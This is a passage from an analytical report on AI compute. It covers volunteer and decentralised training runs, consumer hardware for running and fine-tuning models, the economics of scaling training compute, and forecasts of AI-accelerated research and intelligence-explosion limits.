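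Pluralis's own machines, in a data centre, did all the work of the first and last stages and part of the work of the others. The machines running those two stages provided 30% of the total peak speed. If the company used the same type of card throughout, its machines provided 56% of the total.

Because the data was compressed so heavily, network delay was a harder limit than bandwidth, as it is in a data centre. The volunteers with the shortest delays processed 98 batches a minute, compared with 58 for those with the longest. Faster connections made almost no difference, and the fastest cards did not do the most work.

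Volunteers asked to join from 612 internet addresses, but the system admitted only 60 machines at once, and 404 of the addresses never got in. Larger groups are also slower to coordinate. After the volunteers joined, the shared directory that machines use to find each other took about ten times as long to respond.

### Reinforcement learning and volunteer projects

Reinforcement learning suits scattered hardware better because a model's attempts at a task are independent of one another. INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect's next run, used more than 800 machines to generate attempts with a 32-billion-parameter model, while a separate group of machines updated the model. Generating the attempts took four times as much computation as training on them.

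Sending back a finished attempt takes almost no bandwidth, but every machine must also download the updated model. At 16 bits per number, the model is 64 gigabytes, which takes 85 minutes over a 100-megabit-per-second link. The machines therefore work with a model several updates old. A model of this size also doesn't fit on a gaming card unless the developer stores it at lower precision or splits it among several cards.

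Volunteer science projects have reached much larger scales with work that is even easier to split up. In Folding@home, volunteers' computers simulate how proteins move. Each computer downloads a separate piece of the work, runs it for hours and sends back the result, without contacting the others. According to Epoch AI, the project peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. That is about 270 times the average speed of the Pluralis-8B run, but about 0.02% of the rough total for recent phones and PCs.

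At that speed, 100 days of computation would total about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to GPT-4's training run. Epoch AI uses this figure as one guide to how large training over the internet could become, but the figure holds only if volunteers' machines could train a model as efficiently as they simulate proteins. Even then, about 6,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would match their speed.

Epoch AI also uses Bitcoin as a guide, whose network contains about $30 billion of equipment. Bitcoin's specialised chips can't train neural networks, so the comparison concerns only money. It suggests that paying people could attract far more hardware than relying on volunteers does. But people who invest for profit would probably buy efficient data-centre chips, as Covenant-72B's participants did.

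Epoch AI thinks much larger training runs over the internet are technically possible, but doubts that their organisers can gather enough computing power to catch up with the leading companies this decade. The size of the gap also matters for regulation, because many proposals for monitoring AI assume that the largest models can be trained only in big data centres that governments can find.

### Dearer memory and fewer devices

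The growth of AI data centres is now reducing the supply of consumer devices. IDC estimates that AI orders and supply agreements take up about half of the world's capacity for making memory chips. Gangwar reports that IDC expects the average price of a phone to rise by 28.7% in 2026 and another 16.5% in 2027, to $682.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
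| PCs shipped | 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

Phone shipments would then fall below a billion for the first time since 2012, and 2027 would be the worst year for PCs since 2005. IDC expects some relief in the second half of 2028, though other reports suggest the shortage could last until 2029 or 2030.

The total speed of new phones should fall less than the number shipped, because most of the drop is in cheap phones, which tend to be slower. IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced below $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025, while iPhone shipments barely fall. Memory could be affected more than speed, because manufacturers can save money by putting less of it in each device. Memory already limits which models a phone or PC can run.

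### Running and fine-tuning models

Consumer hardware is much better at running a trained model than at training one from scratch. A single device can run the model by itself, so the slow links between homes don't matter. Memory bandwidth matters most because generating each token requires reading every parameter, and the RTX 5090 has about seven times as much bandwidth per dollar as the H100.

A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 4 gigabytes. The RTX 5090 can read all of it about 450 times a second, so it could generate at most about 450 tokens per second. A laptop whose memory delivers 120 gigabytes per second could generate about 30, which is still faster than most people read. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits in the RTX 5090's memory but would fill all the memory of a 16-gigabyte laptop.

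Data centres recover much of their cost disadvantage by using each read of the parameters for many users at once. A person at home usually runs only one conversation, so most of the graphics card's arithmetic units sit idle until data arrives. But someone who already owns the card pays only for the extra electricity, and private data never leaves the machine.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small amount of new data, can also fit on one card. Training all of the model's 8 billion parameters would take 64 gigabytes of memory. A common shortcut called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original parameters fixed and trains small additional matrices. With the original parameters stored at 4 bits each and 40 million new ones at 8 bytes each, this takes about 4.3 gigabytes, plus the intermediate results.

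Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens takes at most about 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP, which an RTX 5090 at 40% utilisation can do in about an hour and a half. The additional matrices take up 80 megabytes at 16 bits per number, so even the 100-megabit link that took 27 minutes to send a large model's gradient could send them in under 7 seconds.

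## What prices and parallel limits imply for forecasts of training compute

Long before large language models existed, people used the falling price of computation to predict when AI would match human abilities. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) found versions of the same argument in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff and the writer Vernor Vinge. The argument is that hardware keeps improving exponentially, so a computer more powerful than the human brain will be cheap within several decades. On this view, programmers will then probably need no more than two decades to write software with human-level abilities, so human-level AI should arrive before 2060.

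Critics mostly attacked the step from hardware to software, because having a fast computer does not mean knowing how to program it. Sandberg gave some evidence for their view in a blog summary, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but AI had not improved nearly as much. Perhaps AI needed inventions that had to come one after another. In that case, 10,000 researchers probably could not do in one year what 1,000 could do in ten, because they would have to see the results of one experiment before designing the next.

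Shulman and Sandberg then considered what would happen if the software came late. Hardware would have improved far beyond what one human-level AI needs, so the AI's owner could immediately run many copies. This surplus, usually called a hardware overhang, would allow AI to start improving itself very suddenly. If the software came early, a single human-level AI would take up nearly all the hardware a big project could afford. Its owner could add copies only as hardware got cheaper, so progress would be more gradual.

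In the Foresight Institute's *HEPP*, short for "human-equivalent processing power", J. Storrs Hall applied Amdahl's law to thinking to ask whether the new hardware was the right kind. Many processors would help little if intelligence was strongly serial, but the hardware for AI was nearly available if intelligence could run in parallel. Hall thought it could, mainly because the brain is enormously parallel. Search, vision and statistical methods also divide well among processors.

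### The price of a brain

Grace (2015), of AI Impacts, estimated that an hour of computing at 10^13 FLOP/s cost a dollar. She used this price to calculate the hourly cost of matching the brain's computation, according to several published guesses of how much it does. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for an H100 at $3 an hour, running at its peak 16-bit speed.

| Estimate of the brain | FLOP/s | Cost per hour, 2015 | Cost per hour, 2026 |
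|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10^13 | $3 | $0.09 |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 | $1,000 | $30 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, network of spiking neurons | 10^18 | $100,000 | $3,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical detail of each cell | 10^22 | $1 billion | $30 million |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, chemistry of each cell | 10^25 | $1 trillion | $30 billion |

Grace assumed that computation would keep getting ten times cheaper every four years. The cost of the computation in Sandberg and Bostrom's three estimates would then fall to $100 an hour, the price of an expensive human worker, in 2027, 2043 and 2055. Prices have fallen more slowly. Her rate implies a 750-fold fall by late 2026, but the table shows a 33-fold fall, partly from using fewer bits per number. If computation per dollar doubles every two years, a reasonable estimate for AI hardware, the three dates move to about 2035, 2061 and 2081.

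The assumption that hardware would keep improving exponentially held, though almost all of the gain came from parallel chips. Hall was also right that AI could use such chips. But the hardware argument did not account for the difference between running an AI and training one. Hardware that could run a model like the largest Llama 3 was cheap years before anyone could afford to train one. A copy of that model writing 50 tokens a second does about 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, close to Moravec's figure for the brain. Training the model took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, as much arithmetic as running the copy for roughly 30,000 years.

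This also changes Shulman and Sandberg's conclusion. Meta's training cluster did enough arithmetic per second to run about 180,000 copies of the finished model at that speed. Chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so in practice the cluster could run fewer copies, but still a large number. A developer that spends all it can afford on training therefore ends up with a hardware overhang even if the software does not come late.

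### Where the growth in training compute comes from

Because training is the expensive part, forecasters now mostly extrapolate training compute. A simple identity splits it into two factors:

training compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar

The yearly growth factor of training compute is the growth factor of spending multiplied by the growth factor of FLOP per dollar. FLOP per dollar already includes utilisation, so a forecaster who also multiplies by utilisation counts it twice.

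Estimates from 2024 put the growth of training compute at about 4.2 times a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts it at 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. If FLOP per dollar grows as fast as the price-performance of new chips, at 1.49 times a year, spending must grow 2.8 times a year (4.2/1.49) to match the older estimate and 3.4 times a year (5/1.49) to match the newer one. Epoch AI separately estimates that the cost of training grows 3.5 times a year, which is close to the 3.4 required by the newer estimate.

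Longer training runs account for part of this. A developer that rents chips pays for every extra day, so a longer run counts as spending. A developer that owns its chips can train for longer without buying more. Run lengths have grown 1.4 times a year, which leaves a factor of 2.4 for spending on chips:

5 ≈ 1.4 (longer runs) × 1.49 (cheaper computation) × 2.4 (more spending on chips)

Higher utilisation can add little to training compute. Even raising it from 40% to 100%, which is impossible, would multiply training compute by 2.5. That is about seven months' growth at the current rate, and the gain could happen only once.

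Run length has a limit too, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and algorithms. Suppose a run has to finish on a fixed date, and hardware and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g. A run of length L then achieves an amount proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that hardware improves 1.35 times a year and algorithms 3 times, so

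L = 1 / (ln 1.35 + ln 3) = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

If recent trends continue, the longest training runs will reach this length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, developers would need more chips to replace the factor of 1.4. If algorithms began to improve twice as fast, or ninefold a year, the best length would drop to 4.8 months, and developers would need still more chips for the same amount of training.

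### If spending levels off

The next table compares several scenarios. The last column starts from GPT-6 Astra's estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP and ends at 2 × 10^28, where one model predicts that communication between H100s will begin to lower utilisation.

| Assumption | Growth of training compute per year | Years to grow tenfold | Years to reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current trend | 5 times | 1.4 | 1.9 |
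| Runs stop getting longer | 3.6 times | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Spending grows 3.5 times, FLOP per dollar stays flat | 3.5 times | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Spending grows 1.7 times | 2.5 times | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Spending stays flat | 1.49 times | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| Spending and FLOP per dollar both stay flat | None | Never | Never |

Money need not limit the growth of training compute for the next two years. At $3 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, the computation for GPT-6 Astra's training run costs about $2 billion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Even if that budget stayed flat, OpenAI could raise spending on its largest run from 4% of the budget to half, enough for training compute to grow 3.5 times a year for two more years. It would then have to cut back on experiments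 or on serving customers.

Data centres large enough for such runs exist or are expected. Epoch AI's dashboard lists Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest known, with the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. In 90 days at 40% utilisation it could perform about 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP, five times GPT-6 Astra's total. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, which would allow about 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP in the same time.

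Growth will become harder once the leading companies can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and grow a third faster than the world total, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips. Continued growth of 4 times a year would require total investment to rise about 2.7 times a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, investment would reach $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of what the world economy now produces in a year. Epoch AI concludes that this is possible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

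An estimate based on single training runs gives a similar date. If GPT-6 Astra's run lasted 90 days at 40% utilisation, it used the equivalent of 300,000 H100s, or about 1% of a world stock of roughly 30 million. The computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year, while training compute is growing 5 times a year. If the stock grows at the same rate as chip sales, the largest run's share will double every year and reach about a third in 2031. Training compute cannot keep growing at its current rate far beyond that unless chip production grows faster.

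If investment levelled off, growth in total computing power would slow gradually, because new chips add to the ones already installed. Suppose purchases of computing power have been growing 2.5 times a year, then spending stops rising while the computing power each dollar buys keeps growing 1.49 times a year. If no chips wear out, the total stock still grows 1.9 times in the first year, 1.7 times in the second and 1.6 times in the third.

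High GPU rental prices have a more immediate effect on developers who need new contracts. Epoch AI reported in May that GPU-hour prices had risen about 30% during 2026, and named OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause. A 30% rise lowers FLOP per dollar by 23%, so if spending still grows 3.5-fold a year, training compute grows only 2.7-fold. The biggest buyers thus drive up the prices they pay, though contracts signed years ago protect them from some of the increase. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* shows no sign of restraint so far. It reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, and that its compute spending is growing fourfold a year.

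In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected growth in compute to slow, as sceptics do, although they are known for forecasting that very powerful AI will arrive soon.

### Predictions that the gains would run out

Soon after GPT-4's release in 2023, Brian, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that progress in machine learning was close to slowing down. In Brian's view, parallel hardware had been the main source of gains, but splitting work among more chips does not reduce the amount of work, and moving data between them adds to it. Brian described tuning code for a chip as a one-time gain, like removing a wasteful step from a power station, after which only small savings remain. Brian expected growth to slow as the limit shifted from engineering talent to the cost of hardware, and put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI),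 AI that can cheaply do nearly all valuable work, at under 5% by 2043.

The essay's cost figures have held up. Brian quoted an estimate of $30 billion for training a model with 10 trillion parameters that uses all of them for every token. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter would take 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP and cost about $25 billion at $3 per H100-hour. But Brian was badly wrong to advise economists to assume that AI would stay close to its 2023 abilities. Companies were willing to pay far more than before, and they improved their models in ways other than making them larger.

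Most other forecasters were too cautious as well. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, writes that AI seems to have done so in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

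The most detailed sceptical forecast is Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. To count as transformative AGI, they required AI to do nearly all human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. They estimated the probability of each of ten conditions, assuming the earlier ones had been met.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
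| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Economic depression does not derail progress | 95% |

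Multiplying the ten numbers gives 0.4%. The 40% for learning is based on an argument about parallelism. People learn many skills over years, through feedback that comes one attempt at a time, so AI would need a way to learn from simulations or from many attempts at once. Reinforcement learning on language models now does this for mathematics and programming, where a computer can score thousands of attempts in parallel, but skills that need slow feedback from the physical world remain harder.

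The 16% for running costs now looks too low, at least for office work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s and thought AGI would probably need between a ten-thousandth of that and ten thousand times as much. The Llama 3 copy in the earlier example uses 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, less than a millionth of the lower brain estimate. Llama 3 was not AGI, and newer models may be larger and write far more tokens per task, but they could use much more compute than Llama 3 and still be below 10^20 FLOP/s.

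If we set the first three probabilities to 100%, the product of the other seven is still only about 10%. Much of the pessimism therefore comes from robots, factories, regulation and war rather than from algorithms or the price of computation. AI's recent successes in mathematics provide little evidence about those seven conditions. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities almost always produces a small number. They tried to correct for this by estimating each probability as if the earlier conditions had been met, but AI good enough to satisfy the first three would also help engineers design robots and chip factories, perhaps more than the estimates allow for.

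### Evidence that progress is speeding up

Between August and October 2026, a team from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and the team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

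The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

A doubling of overall AI progress would mean that AI has made researchers far more than twice as productive, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's ability depends on both training compute and algorithms. If each contributed half of the old pace and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally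 and the computing power for experiments does not increase, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates about 10 times, because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier, mainly because of METR's report. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. These dates agree fairly well, but several of the extrapolations start from the same estimate for one company and would all be wrong if that estimate is too high.

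Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had good reason to give its more productive researchers more computing power. In the model he uses, software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Tripling progress through labour alone takes 7.4 times as much labour, but if research compute grows in step, three times as much of each is enough. By his calculation, this growth in compute reduces AI's share of the speed-up from 80% to less than half. It would also tie progress in algorithms more closely to the supply of chips, so a plateau in spending would slow both.

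Even so, better algorithms would soften the effect of a plateau. If spending stayed flat, cheaper computation would still increase the training compute of each year's largest run by a factor of 1.49. If algorithmic efficiency also continued to triple each year, the effective compute of the largest run would grow by a factor of about 4.5 a year. A forecast of training compute alone would leave out the gain from algorithms.

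### Whether research itself can run in parallel

A developer can split a training run among 100,000 chips but may not be able to split the invention of the next model among 100,000 AI researchers. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that economists and forecasters have largely ignored this possible limit. Adding an identical factory doubles the output of goods, but adding a second team that makes the same discovery as the first doesn't increase the number of discoveries.

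Standard models do include some loss from adding researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the formula

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

where S is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. With λ = 0.75, doubling the researchers speeds up progress 1.7 times. With β = 2.4, progress slows as technology advances. But the formula has no ceiling: a million times as many researchers would make progress about 32,000 times as fast. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them in several rounds.

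His alternative is that useful research effort equals either the effort available or the amount that current "parallelization technology" can coordinate, whichever is smaller. Software that organises teams of AI agents is one example. Suppose a company has 1,000 AI researchers and can coordinate 10,000. Each year, the number of researchers grows tenfold and the number it can coordinate doubles. After one year it has 10,000 researchers and can use them all. After two years it has 100,000 but can use only 40,000, and from then on its progress depends on how fast coordination improves.

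Forecasts of an intelligence explosion rely on a feedback loop in which AI researchers find better algorithms, which allow the same chips to run more AI researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) presents evidence that this loop could overcome the growing difficulty of new discoveries. In Trammell's model, the outcome also depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it keeps pace with research effort, the explosion happens as predicted. If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, the explosion is slower. If it improves only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, progress speeds up once and then stays at the new rate.

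Trammell gives two reasons why AI research is hard to split into parallel work. Researchers have to learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating one another's work, which gets harder as their number grows. Experiments also include training runs, whose steps must happen in order. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but they do little to shorten an experiment that is already as parallel as it can be.

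One answer is that AI can provide faster researchers as well as more of them. Cotra compares the tenfold gain at Anthropic to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside, which is worth much more than ten colleagues. If adding researchers brings little benefit, developers have more reason to run fewer copies at higher speed. That speed is limited because each token has to pass through every layer of the model in order.

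Faster thinking does not shorten experiments. If a project spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for results, then by Amdahl's law, thinking ten times as fast speeds it up only 1.8 times. Cotra's simple model gives 3.2 times because it assumes researchers can make up for scarce experiments by choosing them better. How far they can do so is a central question for these forecasts. Small, short experiments that reliably predict the results of large ones would help them greatly.

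Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also stresses how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes. If a cycle takes at least a month and doubles the efficiency of algorithms, efficiency can grow by a factor of at most 4,096 in a year. That would be dramatic, but far from the infinite growth that some models predict. A serial limit can therefore rule out the most extreme forecasts while still allowing fast progress.

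Trammell accepts much of the case for rapid progress. AIs doing research can start with the same knowledge and share their full records, so replacing people with AI could let many more researchers work together. Later systems may also have better judgement about which ideas to try. He still expects automation to speed up research a great deal, and treats the limit as something to measure. METR's team found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic within the next year, which suggests any ceiling is not yet close.

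Faster research would increase training compute more slowly than it would improve algorithms. New code can be used the same day, but a better chip design still has to be manufactured. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so companies have already planned most of the sites that could host the largest training runs of 2028.

Trammell suggests measuring the ceiling on research by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. At some group size, extra agents would mostly duplicate others' work. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how quickly that size can grow.
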